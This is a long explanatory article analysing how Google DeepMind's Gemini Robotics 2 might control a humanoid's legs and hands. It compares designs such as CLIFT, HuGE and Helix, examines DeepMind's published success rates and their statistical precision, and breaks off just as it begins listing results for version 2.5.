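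Their method also assumes that the arms are too light to disturb the rest of the body when they move. This is reasonable when the robot handles a plate of snacks, but not in the worked example, where half the robot's weight moves forward with the hand.

Li, Zhang and colleagues cut the hands' acceleration by 50 to 80% with SoFTA, a system that has one controller for the arms and another for the legs and waist. Both receive readings from the whole body. The researchers also tried a single controller, but the goals of steadying the hands and staying upright interfered with each other. When they penalised hand movement heavily, the robot became worse at staying on its feet. Separate networks can therefore control the whole body, so long as they coordinate.

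The simplest way to avoid jolts from footfalls is for the robot to stop walking before it does anything delicate. The cameras and the target then stay still, apart from any movement the reach causes. Walking, stopping and then reaching may be a good design choice, even if it makes a less impressive demonstration.

### How quickly the robot must decide

A humanoid must correct its balance much faster than it needs to make task decisions. An instruction such as "put the can in the bin" usually stays valid for many seconds. With the centre of mass 1 metre up, the formula in *Modeling and Control of Legged Robots* implies that an uncorrected balance error grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.32 seconds.

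The table combines figures for SoFTA with figures for two robot systems from *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey by Kadam and Parsa (2026). The two are MemER, which has a memory of earlier images, and GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoids.

| Decision | Approximate rate per second | System |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next part of the task | 1 | MemER |
| Interpret the images and instruction | 10 | GR00T N1 |
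| Set new targets for the legs and waist | 50 | SoFTA |
| Set new targets for the arms during walking | 100 | SoFTA |
| Output movement commands | 120 | GR00T N1 |

These systems run on different hardware and do different jobs, so the exact ratios mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is large. Between corrections, a balance error grows by about 6% at 50 decisions a second and nearly triples at three a second, which is the upper end of the range for the largest version of Google's older RT-2 model.

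SoFTA controls the legs more slowly than the arms because, Li and colleagues explain, legs can steer the body only through separate contacts with the ground, whereas arms can make fine corrections continuously. Faster control also tends to make a controller more sensitive to differences between the simulator and the real robot. So 50 decisions a second can be enough for the legs, provided each one uses fresh information.

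A VLA's action chunks don't meet that condition by themselves, because each is based on an image that is already out of date. A balance error more than doubles during the first Gemini Robotics model's 250-millisecond delay. SoFTA avoids the delay by balancing without cameras. Its controllers use measurements of the joints' positions and speeds, the body's rate of rotation and the direction of gravity.

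## How one model can command legs and hands together

DeepMind says a single VLA controls Apollo 2's whole body. In the launch post, Parada writes that Gemini Robotics 2 can control full humanoids "from feet to fingertips", as well as two-armed robots. According to humanoid.guide, DeepMind says the same checkpoint ran on Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands, Apollo 2 with Inspire hands, and a two-armed Franka with a gripper.

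The single-checkpoint claim covers only the VLA's weights, not any software beneath the VLA. That software presumably differs between the robots, since a pair of arms on a fixed base doesn't need anything to keep it upright.

The claim also leaves open how one set of weights produces commands for such different bodies. Kadam and Parsa list several methods that other developers use. RDT-1B, for example, has one common set of outputs in which each number has a fixed physical meaning. X-VLA learns a short code for each data source, which identifies the kind of robot. If Gemini Robotics 2 used common outputs, the leg outputs could go unused on the Franka.

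### What DeepMind has not published

DeepMind published much more about version 1.5. The web page for *Gemini Robotics 1.5* lists the model's inputs and outputs and links to a model card and a technical report. The pages for versions 2 and 2.5 have none of these. A web search finds model cards for the planner and for On-Device 2 but not for the main VLA, and the only technical report the launch post mentions is about safety.

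The launch post and product pages leave out four things that matter for whole-body control:

- The architecture. The VLA could be one network or several. Google DeepMind (2026) names Gemini 3.5 Flash as the basis of the planner, but the company hasn't named the model beneath the VLA.
- The command format. The VLA could output joint angles, hand positions, walking speeds or some internal code.
- The control rate, or how often the robot receives new commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* (2026), a blog post that compares the system with its competitors, notes the same gap.
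- Balance. A separate low-level controller may keep Apollo 2 upright, and either DeepMind or Apptronik could have built it.

The card for the smaller VLA, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists the robot's joint readings among the inputs and says that the model builds on Gemini Robotics 1.5 technology. That makes it more likely that the larger VLA also receives joint readings, which the documents for version 1.5 left unclear.

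The card also recommends low-level controllers for balance. However, DeepMind tested On-Device 2 mainly on two-armed tasks with a standing robot, and the card lists the risks of whole-body control as outside the model's scope. So the advice shows how DeepMind expects its customers to divide the work when they use the smaller model, and Apollo 2 may work differently. *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* says both VLAs leave balance to low-level controllers. This may well be right, but DeepMind hasn't confirmed it for the main model.

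DeepMind's product page for version 2.5 says that the model itself balances the robot's centre of gravity, which seems to suggest the opposite. This could mean that the VLA corrects a stumble within a fraction of a second, or that it chooses postures in which the robot can stand, for example by moving the hips back during a reach. The second job is much slower, and a VLA could do it with a separate controller underneath.

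### One VLA or two

Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* (2026) quotes a WIRED report in which two VLAs handle full-body motion and the motion of the robot's hands or grippers. Bonk's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* (2026) gives a similar account. Readers could easily conclude that one VLA moves the body and the other moves the hands.

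DeepMind's list of models suggests a simpler explanation, that a single VLA controls both the body and the hands. The release contains one planner and two VLAs, Gemini Robotics 2 and On-Device 2. SiliconANGLE reports that the planner can send its instructions to one of the two. If one VLA moved the body and the other the hands, the planner would have to send instructions to both at once.

On-Device 2 would also be a strange choice for the hands, because its model card lists robots with many degrees of freedom as a known weakness, and a SharpaWave hand has 22. The WIRED sentence therefore probably summarizes the whole product family. DeepMind's updated model page for version 2.5 still lists one main VLA and one lightweight VLA.

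Parada attributes control of the feet to the VLA. In principle, the planner could direct the walking instead, by calling a navigation program. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planner can call any function that a developer defines, and The Next Web reports that Google showed it steering Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack. A planner that called a navigation program to reach the shelf and a VLA to use the hands could reproduce much of the watering-can demonstration, but that design would contradict DeepMind's description.

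### Walking commands and a separate leg controller

The simplest way to add legs to an upper-body VLA is to add a few numbers to its output. Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, did this with a Unitree G1. They followed the design of Ψ0, an open model for humanoids that Wei, Jing and colleagues published in March 2026. In the CLIFT version, one cycle runs as follows:

1. The VLA receives the instruction, images from two cameras in the robot's head, the positions of the upper-body joints, the torso's tilt and heading, and the height of the robot's base.
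2. It outputs an action chunk. For each moment, the chunk contains target angles for the arm and hand joints and three numbers for the lower body: forward speed, sideways speed and the direction to face.
3. A low-level controller, trained by reinforcement learning, turns these commands into targets for all the joints and keeps the robot balanced.
4. When the robot has carried out the chunk, the VLA receives new images and produces the next one.

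In this design, "one model" means that the same VLA decides where the robot goes and what its hands do, but not how far a knee bends or exactly where a foot lands.

The advantage is that the VLA has very little to learn about legs. This would suit DeepMind, which had plenty of recordings from robots without legs and few from Apollo when it trained version 1.5. The company could keep most of what the model had learned about arms and add a few new outputs. The leg controller could learn in simulation, where falls wouldn't damage a robot.

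The disadvantage is that the VLA can trigger only movements that the commands can specify. The three numbers in CLIFT can't specify a crouch, which Apollo 2 needs for low shelves, so DeepMind would have to add something like body height and torso lean. Liu and colleagues describe a group of similar systems whose controllers adjust posture as well as walking.

Even with those additions, the VLA couldn't specify where the robot puts its feet. It could command the robot to walk towards a pedal bin, but not to put a foot on the pedal. The movements in DeepMind's launch post, such as walking, crouching and stretching, don't require that precision, so they are compatible with the design.

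Another weakness is that the robot may not follow the VLA's commands exactly. If the controller makes the robot walk 10% too slowly, a robot that should cover 2 metres stops 20 cm short, and the VLA has to detect the error from the next images. The VLA may also command a reach that the legs can't support. The controller then has to prioritise either the hand's target or the robot's balance, with no information about the purpose of the reach.

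### CLIFT: a Gemini model on a humanoid with legs

In the CLIFT study, published in July 2026, researchers from UC Berkeley, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA tested this design on a real robot with a Gemini model. They used the first Gemini Robotics On-Device, from 2025, so the results don't measure Gemini Robotics 2 or On-Device 2.

The researchers had no access to the model's weights. They uploaded recordings to DeepMind's fine-tuning service, which trained the model further and returned a specialised version. Google's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* (2025) describes the output only as "robot actions as numerical values". Some of those numbers could therefore be walking speeds, even though DeepMind designed the model for manipulation.

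All three tasks took place at a table:

- Box packing: the robot grasps an object with a three-fingered hand and puts it in a box.
- Cup insertion: one hand steadies a cup carrier while the other picks up a bottle and inserts it.
- Plate handover: one hand picks up a plate and passes it to the other, which puts it down at a target.

The G1 stood on its own legs throughout. Its cameras and hands shifted with its body, which makes these tasks harder than they would be for arms bolted to a table. But the robot didn't have to cross a room, crouch to the floor or reach into a low shelf.

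Each chunk lasted 1.6 seconds, and the VLA didn't produce another until the robot had finished it, so the VLA can't have been keeping the robot upright. According to the capture point formula, an uncorrected balance error would grow about 150-fold in 1.6 seconds for a robot whose centre of mass is 1 metre up, and in practice the robot would fall before then. A robot as short as the G1 would fall even faster.

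#### Learning from demonstrations, then from practice

The researchers recorded two hours of demonstrations for each task. The operator wore a virtual-reality headset and ankle trackers and held two controllers, and software turned the operator's pose into movements of the robot's whole body. After training on these recordings, the model succeeded in 93% of attempts at box packing, 70% at cup insertion and 53% at the plate handover.

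If a model is trained only on demonstrations, its data covers the situations that a skilled person got into, but not the others that the robot gets into through its own mistakes. A separate leg controller makes this problem worse, because the same chunk of actions can have different results depending on delays, contact with objects and how closely the controller follows its commands.

Chen and colleagues therefore let the robot practise. One round worked like this:

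1. The robot made 100 attempts at each task.
2. A scoring model rated the attempts moment by moment for progress, quality of movement and safety.
3. Software compared each chunk with chunks from other attempts that had started from a similar-looking scene. It labelled a chunk positive if its score was in the top 30% of that group, and negative otherwise.
4. The researchers uploaded the demonstrations and all the labelled attempts, and the service trained the original model on them from the beginning.
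5. When they ran the new version, they gave it the positive label as part of its input, so that it would favour the kind of movement that had scored well.

The scoring model needed little human work. One expert chose the better attempt in each of 100 pairs. GPT-5.5 then proposed 12 sets of scores for each attempt, and the researchers kept the sets that agreed best with the expert's choices. They trained a smaller model on these scores and used it for every task and both rounds.

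Comparing movements from similar scenes matters because a movement can be good even if the attempt fails. Suppose the bottle has tipped over and the robot grasps it again, but then drops it. The recovery might score badly against all other movements but still be one of the best attempts to deal with a fallen bottle, in which case the next version of the model can learn from it.

This helped with the plate handover. The success rate was about 84% when the researchers kept only the best 30% of complete attempts, and 96% when they included every attempt and labelled each one chunk by chunk. On the two easier tasks, which had plenty of successes to learn from, the methods did about equally well.

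#### Results and the comparison with π0.5

The researchers put a second model through the same process, using the same demonstrations, scoring model and number of practice attempts. This model was π0.5, a VLA with public weights from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Task | Gemini On-Device, demonstrations only | Gemini On-Device, after two rounds | π0.5, demonstrations only | π0.5, after two rounds |
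|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box packing | 93% | 100% | 59% | 76% |
| Cup insertion | 70% | 98% | 50% | 56% |
| Plate handover | 53% | 96% | 5% | 30% |

Each success rate for the Gemini model comes from 100 attempts. The figures for π0.5 are less certain because the paper reports them inconsistently. Elsewhere, it gives π0.5 a 46% success rate on both cup insertion and the plate handover, compared with 88% and 84% for the Gemini model. The gap is large whichever figures are used.

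The gap also remained large when the researchers, who had access to π0.5's weights, changed the network so that the positive and negative labels acted directly on its internal calculations. The modified model reached 48% on cup insertion and 40% on the plate handover. The researchers tried only one such change, so better use of the open weights might have narrowed the gap.

When π0.5 lost its grip on a bottle, it often continued the inserting motion with an empty hand. The Gemini model more often detected the failure and tried again. By the second round, it also did things that nobody had demonstrated, such as turning a box with its fingers to make it easier to grasp.

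Chen and colleagues suspect that the Gemini model did better because it had already learned from more varied robot data. They couldn't test this, because the two models also differ in architecture and size. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the Gemini model, though the team tested both models under the same conditions.

The researchers measured the near-perfect scores on fixed starting layouts, with five for the plate handover, ten for cup insertion and six for box packing. The robot had practiced on the same layouts. The 96% therefore shows that it mastered five table layouts after about 200 practice attempts, but is little evidence of how it would do with a sixth.

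The study shows that a Gemini VLA can work through a separate controller on a humanoid that balances on its own legs. It also suggests that practice on the real robot can make up for some of the mismatch between the VLA and the controller. Walking would be a harder test, because a robot moving at 0.3 metres a second covers 48 cm during a 1.6-second chunk and could walk into the shelf before the VLA received another image. Chunks would have to be shorter, or the robot would have to interrupt them.

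### One code for the movement of the whole body

The VLA can also send the controller a description of how the whole body should move. HuGE, which Liu and colleagues built for the same Unitree robot, works this way. For each moment, its VLA outputs 66 numbers. Two set whether each hand is open or closed, and the other 64 encode a body movement. A separate controller called SONIC uses this code and the robot's current joint readings to compute commands for the joints.

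Here the VLA has more influence over the legs. It can choose a movement in which the robot leans, steps and reaches at once, whereas a VLA that outputs arm angles and a walking speed has to coordinate two separate sets of commands. "One model" then means that one model selects coordinated movements and a second carries them out.

In simulation, HuGE's tasks included football, opening a door and sitting on a sofa, which would be difficult or impossible to specify with a walking speed and a heading. The simplest of three versions succeeded in 37% of attempts at football, 88% at the door and 53% at the sofa, but failed every attempt at a task called DoubleDesk. These figures come from 60 attempts per task, before the models had the extra training on recordings of people.

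The same experiments suggest that developers can't add leg control to an existing vision-language model without retraining that model. The simplest version failed every attempt at all seven tasks when the researchers trained only the part that produces movement, but succeeded in 55% of attempts on average when they trained the whole network. Something similar may be true of Gemini Robotics 2, in which case the change from version 1.5 involved retraining much of the model.

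The drawback is that the VLA can command only movements for which SONIC has a code. The codes are also hard for people to interpret. An engineer can limit a robot's walking speed by capping a speed command, but there is no obvious way to do this with 64 numbers that have no individual meaning.

HuGE's hands can only open and close, so they are too simple for Apollo 2's tasks, such as tying a knot. DeepMind could solve this by combining a code for the body with separate targets for each finger.

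### Layers that run at different speeds

Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, divides the work by speed. *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* describes its Helix system as a stack of learned layers:

1. A vision-language model interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second.
2. A faster network uses the result to produce movements 200 times a second.
3. In Helix 02, which Figure released in January 2026, a further layer handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

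The blog post misdates the launch of Gemini Robotics 2, so its details need some caution. But the first two layers it describes match what Kadam and Parsa call a dual system, in which a slow vision-language model passes its internal features to a fast action module and the two are trained together. These features are lists of numbers that can hold much more information than a simple walking command, which gives only a speed and a heading, so the faster layers can use them to coordinate every joint.

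The speeds make sense if balance errors grow as the capture-point formula implies. The table shows how much an error grows before the next update, assuming a centre of mass 1 metre above the ground.

| Part of the system | Time between updates | Growth of a balance error |
|---|---|---|
| VLA in CLIFT | 1.6 seconds | About 150-fold |
| Vision-language layer in Helix | About 0.125 seconds | About 50% |
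| Movement layer in Helix | 0.005 seconds | 1.6% |
| Balance layer in Helix 02 | 0.001 seconds | 0.3% |

By this measure alone, 200 updates a second would be fast enough for balance. The extra layer in Helix 02 is probably there more to handle sudden changes in force on the robot when a foot or hand hits something.

In a layered system, "one model" means several networks that a company trains to work together and releases under one name. DeepMind used the term this way for the first Gemini Robotics VLA, which it split between a data centre and the robot. Kadam and Parsa point out that DeepMind never described how the two parts were connected or trained. A later version could have gained another, faster part for the legs and still be called "one VLA".

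A layered system can fail when its layers work from different information. If someone moves the green bin, the fast layer keeps moving the hand toward the old position until the slow layer updates. That takes about an eighth of a second in Helix but could take longer if the slow layer runs in a data centre and the connection is poor. The cause of a failure is also harder to find. If the robot misses the bin, the slow layer may have estimated the bin's position incorrectly, or the fast layer may have responded incorrectly to an accurate estimate.

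### A VLA that sets every joint itself

Read most literally, "from feet to fingertips" means that the VLA outputs a target for every joint, from the ankles to the last joint of each finger. The motors would move to those targets with nothing in between to correct the robot's balance, so one model would control the whole body by itself.

The number of joints isn't the main obstacle. Controlling a G1 with two SharpaWave hands would take 73 numbers for each moment, 44 for the hands and 29 for the rest of the body, and HuGE's VLA already outputs 66.

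Timing is a much bigger problem, because the first Gemini Robotics model responded to images too slowly to keep a humanoid balanced. A smaller or faster network could reduce the delay, but Kadam and Parsa found that most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which makes them hard to run 50 times a second on a robot.

The training data would be a problem too. In CLIFT, a controller kept the robot upright while a person demonstrated the task. In recordings like these, the legs make many small corrections in response to what the robot's sensors measured at that instant. A VLA that learned to copy these corrections would make them too late. The recordings would also contain few serious stumbles, because demonstrators try to avoid them.

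If it worked, the design would remove the mismatch between the motion the VLA commands and the motion a separate controller produces. The VLA could place a foot on a pedal or brace a knee against a drawer. It could also learn trade-offs that a separate controller can't make, such as letting the robot sway a little to keep a full watering can level.

Ψ0, HuGE and Helix 02 all put a faster component between the vision-language part and the legs. A robot that walks slowly enough to keep its centre of mass above its feet might manage without fast corrections, because the VLA would only have to choose safe postures, but a push or a slippery floor could still make it fall.

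### Which design Gemini Robotics 2 probably uses

Gemini Robotics 2 most likely has some kind of fast controller beneath or inside the VLA. This fits the delays in DeepMind's earlier models and the advice in the On-Device 2 card. It also fits the first Gemini Robotics report, which put stable mobility in the lowest levels of a robot's software.

It is harder to say what the VLA sends to that controller. Simple walking and posture commands would be the easiest addition to version 1.5, and DeepMind had people who knew the method. CLIFT has two DeepMind authors, Peng Xu and Jinyu Xie, who also appear in the credits for Gemini Robotics 2. That is only weak evidence that Gemini Robotics 2 uses such commands, because the credits list well over a hundred people and the design was already public. A code for whole-body movement or a layered system would fit DeepMind's statements equally well.

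DeepMind's early-access partners could narrow this down without seeing the model's code by pausing the VLA and gently pushing the robot. A robot with a separate balance controller would step or sway to recover, while one that relied on the VLA for balance would probably fall. To find out how much control the VLA has over the legs, they could ask the robot to press a pedal or nudge a box with its foot, which a VLA that outputs only walking speed and posture could not make it do.

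The answer affects how useful the claimed single checkpoint would be to a robot maker. If the VLA relies on a separate controller, a maker who wants to use it on a different humanoid also needs a controller for that body, and the VLA may need training with it. CLIFT suggests that this can take substantial work even for tabletop tasks. If the VLA's own weights handle balance, the maker would need only the checkpoint, but DeepMind would have had to train the model to balance that particular body.

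### What was new "for the first time"

Parada writes that "for the first time, our model can now control entire humanoid robots". The important word is "our". Other developers had already published VLAs for whole humanoids:

| System | When | What the vision-language part passes on | What moves the legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 02 | January 2026 | Internal features, to a faster movement network | Faster learned layers, including one for balance |
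| Ψ0 | March 2026 | Arm and hand targets, with motion commands for the lower body | A separate controller |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | July 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| HuGE | October 2026 | A code for whole-body movement, with open or closed hands | A separate controller |

WholeBodyVLA, another research system for humanoids, was on the programme of the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, also before DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2. Gemini Robotics 2 was therefore DeepMind's first system of this kind, but others had already built similar ones.

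Parada's claim needs a small qualification, even among DeepMind's own models. In CLIFT, a Gemini On-Device model had already produced speed and heading commands for a humanoid's legs, but only for work at a table and only after outside researchers had fine-tuned it. The claim is still fair if it means that DeepMind's main VLA can now walk a humanoid to an object and use its hands there.

The more distinctive claim is that the same checkpoint also controls a second kind of hand and a robot with no legs. Ψ0 and HuGE are models for humanoids, and Chen and colleagues had to fine-tune Gemini On-Device separately for the G1. If the claim is accurate, DeepMind added leg control to a general model that can still control other robots, which is arguably harder than building a VLA for one humanoid.

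## The new tasks and how often the robot completes them

Gemini Robotics 2 can make the Apollo 2 robot pick up an object in one part of a room and put it down in another, which DeepMind's earlier models couldn't do. In the company's own tests, the robot picked objects up from a shelf in about three out of four attempts, and from the floor in fewer than half. Those tests cover only some of the tasks in the launch demonstrations.

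### The watering can, part by part

In the watering-can demonstration, Apollo 2 carries a can from a table to a bin on a bottom shelf. The Next Web, adding to Parada's account, reports that the robot bent down before placing the can. The accompanying table compares each part of the task with what version 1.5 could do and gives the most closely related success rate that DeepMind has published for version 2.

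| Part | Could version 1.5 do it? | Nearest published rate for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the table | No | None |
| Pick up the can | Yes, if a person had put the robot at the table | 68.4%, for objects on a table |
| Step across to the shelves with the can | No | None |
| Lower the body to the bottom shelf | No | None, though picking objects up from the floor has a rate of 45.7% |
| Put the can in the bin | Yes, if the bin was within arm's reach | None |

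Three of the five parts are new. The pick-up is also harder than it was for version 1.5, although the arms do much the same thing. With version 1.5, a person presumably positioned the robot at a convenient distance from the objects. Apollo 2 has to reach from wherever it stopped walking. If it stops 10 cm too far from the table, it has to lean further or take another step before it can grasp the handle.

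DeepMind gives no success rate for the whole errand. Unless a watering can is easier to grasp than the objects in the tests, the rate is probably below 68.4%, because the robot can also fail at the other four parts. If each of those succeeded 95% of the time, the robot would complete the errand in 0.684 × 0.95⁴, or about 56%, of attempts. This assumes that the robot was already at the table when the table tests began. If the tests included the walk, the 68.4% already includes any failures in walking, and the estimate becomes 0.684 × 0.95³, or about 59%.

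### Shelves and a cluttered room

Tidying shelves probably demands less of the legs. Slashdot, quoting WIRED, describes a video in which Apollo 2 did this with SharpaWave hands, after DeepMind had trained the model for the task. Version 1.5 could already put an object on a rack or in a container within reach, so it could at least attempt most of the work on a middle shelf. The new parts would be stepping along the shelves and reaching those too high or too low for a robot with a fixed stance.

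Tidying a room is much more demanding. Parada lists walking, crouching, stretching and handling objects. Bonk reports that the launch video includes robots cleaning up trash. For each object on the floor, the robot has to walk over, get down, grasp it, stand up without dropping it, carry it to a bin and release it. Version 1.5 could have managed only the grasp and the release, and only if the object and the bin were both in front of the robot.

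The robot also has to repeat this cycle for every object, so even a moderate failure rate in one step makes it unlikely to finish the job. Picking things up from the floor has the lowest published success rate of the whole-body tasks.

### DeepMind's success rates

DeepMind's launch post shows the task completion rates in a chart. humanoid.guide and gmagazine reproduce values from the chart as text, and an article on eesel.ai gives the figure for the Franka's insertion task. One checkpoint produced all the results.

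| Robot and hands | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Ziplock bag | 40% |
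| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Dustpan | 32% |
| Two-armed Franka, gripper | General pick and place | 74.2% |
| Two-armed Franka, gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |

Only the first three rows are results for whole-body control, and all three are for picking something up. There is no success rate for walking to a target, carrying an object or putting it down on a low shelf. It's also unclear whether Apollo 2 walked in these tests and, if so, how far.

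The low completion rate at floor level may be partly due to balance, since the robot has to bend its legs and move its hips back to reach that low. Grasping is also harder there and may be the main cause. The fingers have little room to get under an object, the object is further from the cameras in the robot's head, and the robot's arms may block the view. Losing balance and fumbling the object both count as failures, but they need different fixes, and losing balance could damage the robot. DeepMind hasn't published how often each occurred.

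At table height, the humanoid did almost as well as the Franka, whose arms have a fixed base. The humanoid succeeded 68.4% of the time at picking up objects, and the Franka succeeded 74.2% of the time at pick and place, which also includes putting the object down. If the two tests used similar objects, standing on legs lowered the model's success rate only slightly at this height. That's a big assumption, and the hands were different too.

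The largest gap in the table is between two tasks that depend on the hands rather than the legs. Apollo 2 unscrewed a bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in only 36%. To unscrew a bulb, the fingers only have to grip and turn it, because the thread guides it out. To screw one in, the robot must first line the bulb up with the socket and start the thread without tilting it. Someone who saw a video of the robot unscrewing a bulb would probably expect it to be good at screwing one in. According to humanoid.guide, DeepMind acknowledges that dexterous work with several fingers remains challenging.

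The Franka did better at precise insertion than at "general" pick-and-place, even though insertion ought to be harder. "General" probably means that the pick-and-place test included a wide range of objects, while an insertion task uses the same few parts repeatedly.

### How many attempts the figures could be based on

Neither Parada's text nor the reproductions of the chart give the number of attempts, but the percentages narrow it down. The smallest number of attempts that rounds to the shelf result of 76.3% is 38, with 29 successes. For the floor result of 45.7%, it is 35, with 16 successes. The table result of 68.4% could be 13 successes in 19 attempts, or 26 in 38, which would match the smallest possible number for the shelf.

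The pattern is even clearer for the SharpaWave hands, whose five success rates are all multiples of 4%, as they would be if DeepMind had tried each task 25 times. If the rates were arbitrary whole numbers, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand.

None of this is certain, because larger tests can give the same percentages. For example, 32 successes out of 70 is also 45.7%. The next table shows how precise the rates would be if the smaller numbers are right. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from Wilson's formula, a standard method for success rates from small samples.

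| Task | Successes that fit | Reported rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up from a shelf | 29 of 38 | 76.3% | 61–87% |
| Pick up from a table | 26 of 38 | 68.4% | 53–81% |
| Pick up from the floor | 16 of 35 | 45.7% | 30–62% |
| Unscrew a bulb | 23 of 25 | 92% | 75–98% |
| Screw in a bulb | 9 of 25 | 36% | 20–55% |

The shelf and the table differ by only three successes, which isn't good evidence that Apollo 2 is better at shelves. The evidence for a difference between the shelf and the floor is stronger, because if the robot were equally good at both, a gap this large would occur less than once in a hundred such comparisons. If it were equally good at the table and the floor, a gap as large as the one between them would occur about once in twenty, which only suggests a real difference.

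On its four weaker tasks with the SharpaWave hands, the robot failed more often than it succeeded, completing each task in 8 to 11 of 25 attempts. These differences are too small to show which task is hardest.

The ranges reflect only chance, not the effects of different objects, lighting or floors. A robot that picks up 46% of the objects in DeepMind's laboratory could do much worse on a rug.

### Clearing five objects from the floor

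A household chore usually involves more than one object, so the chance of finishing one without a failed attempt is lower than the 45.7% success rate for a single attempt. If the robot has to pick up five objects from the floor and each attempt is independent, the chance that it picks up all five on the first try is 0.457⁵, or about 2%.

Retries help a lot. With one retry for each object, the robot fails to pick up a particular object only if it fails twice, so its chance of success with that object is

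1 − (1 − p)² = 1 − 0.543² ≈ 0.705.

The chance of clearing all five is then 0.705⁵, or about 17%. The same calculation for the other two surfaces shows how much this chance depends on the starting rate.

| Where the five objects are | No retries | One retry each |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 26% | 75% |
| Table | 15% | 59% |
| Floor | 2% | 17% |

With two retries per object, the robot's chance of clearing the floor rises to 42%. The robot would need to be allowed up to seven attempts per object to clear the floor nine times out of ten. These results are very sensitive to the success rate for a single attempt. If the true rate for the floor is 30%, the chance of clearing it with one retry per object is about 3%, and if the rate is 62%, the chance is about 46%.

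The weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. If a toy has rolled under a chair, a robot that failed to reach it once will probably fail again. In the extreme case, Apollo 2 would always succeed with 46% of objects and never with the rest, so retries wouldn't help. A failed grasp can also push the object further away. But it might instead push the object somewhere easier to reach, or the robot might approach from a better angle the second time.

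The robot must also notice when it fails. In DeepMind's system this is partly the job of the ER model, and Google says the latest version can verify success and suggest corrections. It located key moments in videos with 91.3% accuracy, which isn't the same as detecting a dropped sock. If it did detect 91.3% of failed pick-ups, the chance of clearing the floor with one retry per item would be 15%, compared with 17% if it detected every failure, so grasping is a much bigger problem than checking.

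The calculation covers only the pick-up, so it leaves out later steps where the robot could fail, such as the walk to the bin. But it also counts picking up four objects out of five as a failure. On average, Apollo 2 would pick up two or three of the five at the first try, which would still leave the room tidier. How useful that is depends on whether someone has to supervise the robot.

### Why the scores of version 1.5 aren't comparable

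DeepMind's main results for version 1.5 on Apollo are progress scores, not success rates, so readers can't tell from the published figures how much better version 2 is.

If full marks mean that the robot has completed the task, an average progress score can't be lower than the success rate, and it is often much higher. For example, a robot that tries ten times to put an object in a bag might succeed four times and earn half marks the other six times for grasping the object. Its progress score would be 70%, but its success rate would be only 40%. If that robot were running the older model, comparing its 70% progress score with version 2's 68.4% success rate would make the older model look slightly better, even though it completed the task in a much smaller share of its attempts.

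Success rates for version 1.5, which DeepMind charted in an appendix, would be a fairer basis for comparison, but the tests still differ. Version 1.5 worked at a table on tasks such as packing a bag. Version 2 did other tasks, probably on a newer robot with different hands. DeepMind could compare the models directly at table height by running both on the same Apollo 2 with the same objects. They can't be compared on picking things up from the floor, because version 1.5 couldn't lower the robot to reach that far.

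### Slow movement and other criticisms

The Next Web reports that the robots are slow, pause to think and are far from ready for homes. Parada concedes that they need to move faster. DeepMind's launch post doesn't give a walking speed or the time any task took, so it's unclear how much slower Apollo 2 is than a person.

Pauses and slow movement are separate problems. Faster computing would shorten the pauses. Slow walking may be a deliberate choice, because a slow robot is easier to keep balanced and less dangerous if it hits something. If so, making it walk faster could reduce the success rate.

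Failed attempts also take time. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a robot that keeps trying until it succeeds needs 1/p attempts per object on average. At a 46% success rate, five objects on the floor would take about 11 attempts. If each took 30 seconds, a figure chosen only for illustration, the attempts alone would last five and a half minutes. Moving 30% faster would cut that time by a little under a quarter, while raising the success rate to 70% at the same speed would cut it by about a third.

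Another objection is that DeepMind chose the videos, and a clip of one success looks the same whether the robot succeeds 92% of the time or 36%. But DeepMind also published success rates for the tasks in its chart, which many makers of polished robot videos don't do, as a blog post by the company Labellerr points out. Several of the rates are unflattering, and a company that wanted only to impress probably wouldn't have drawn attention to a robot that fails at a dustpan two times out of three. There are no such rates for the watering can or the cluttered room, only demonstrations, and DeepMind still chose the tasks and the objects.

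The whole-body demonstrations can also be fairly criticized as just pick-and-place, in which a robot grasps an object, moves it and lets go. The watering can has a handle that is easy to grasp, dropping an object into the bin takes little precision, and the three measured tasks don't include the placing. The harder manipulation in the release, such as tying knots and sealing bags, depends on the fingers and not the legs. The dustpan task may be an exception if Apollo 2 did it on the floor, but DeepMind appears to count it as a test of the hands. No published result covers a task that is clearly hard for both the hands and the legs, such as plugging in a cable behind a desk.

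Still, simple pick-and-place is a reasonable start. Many household chores consist mainly of putting things where they belong, so a robot that did this reliably at any height would be useful even if it couldn't tie a knot.

Defenders of the technology can also point to how quickly it is improving. Gemini Robotics 2 came ten months after version 1.5, which couldn't make a robot walk, and version 2.5 followed less than four months later.

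### Version 2.5 on more than 200 tasks

DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks and compared it with an earlier model. Success rates rose by 30 to 100%, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster. The most detailed account of the results is *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西.

The increase of 30 to 100% is relative. A 30% increase could take a success rate from 50% to 65%, and a 100% increase could take it from 40% to 80%, so even a 100% increase doesn't mean that the robot now succeeds every time. Without the average success rates, readers can't tell whether the robot now completes a typical task 40% of the time or 90%.

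智东西 also gives before-and-after rates for seven tasks:

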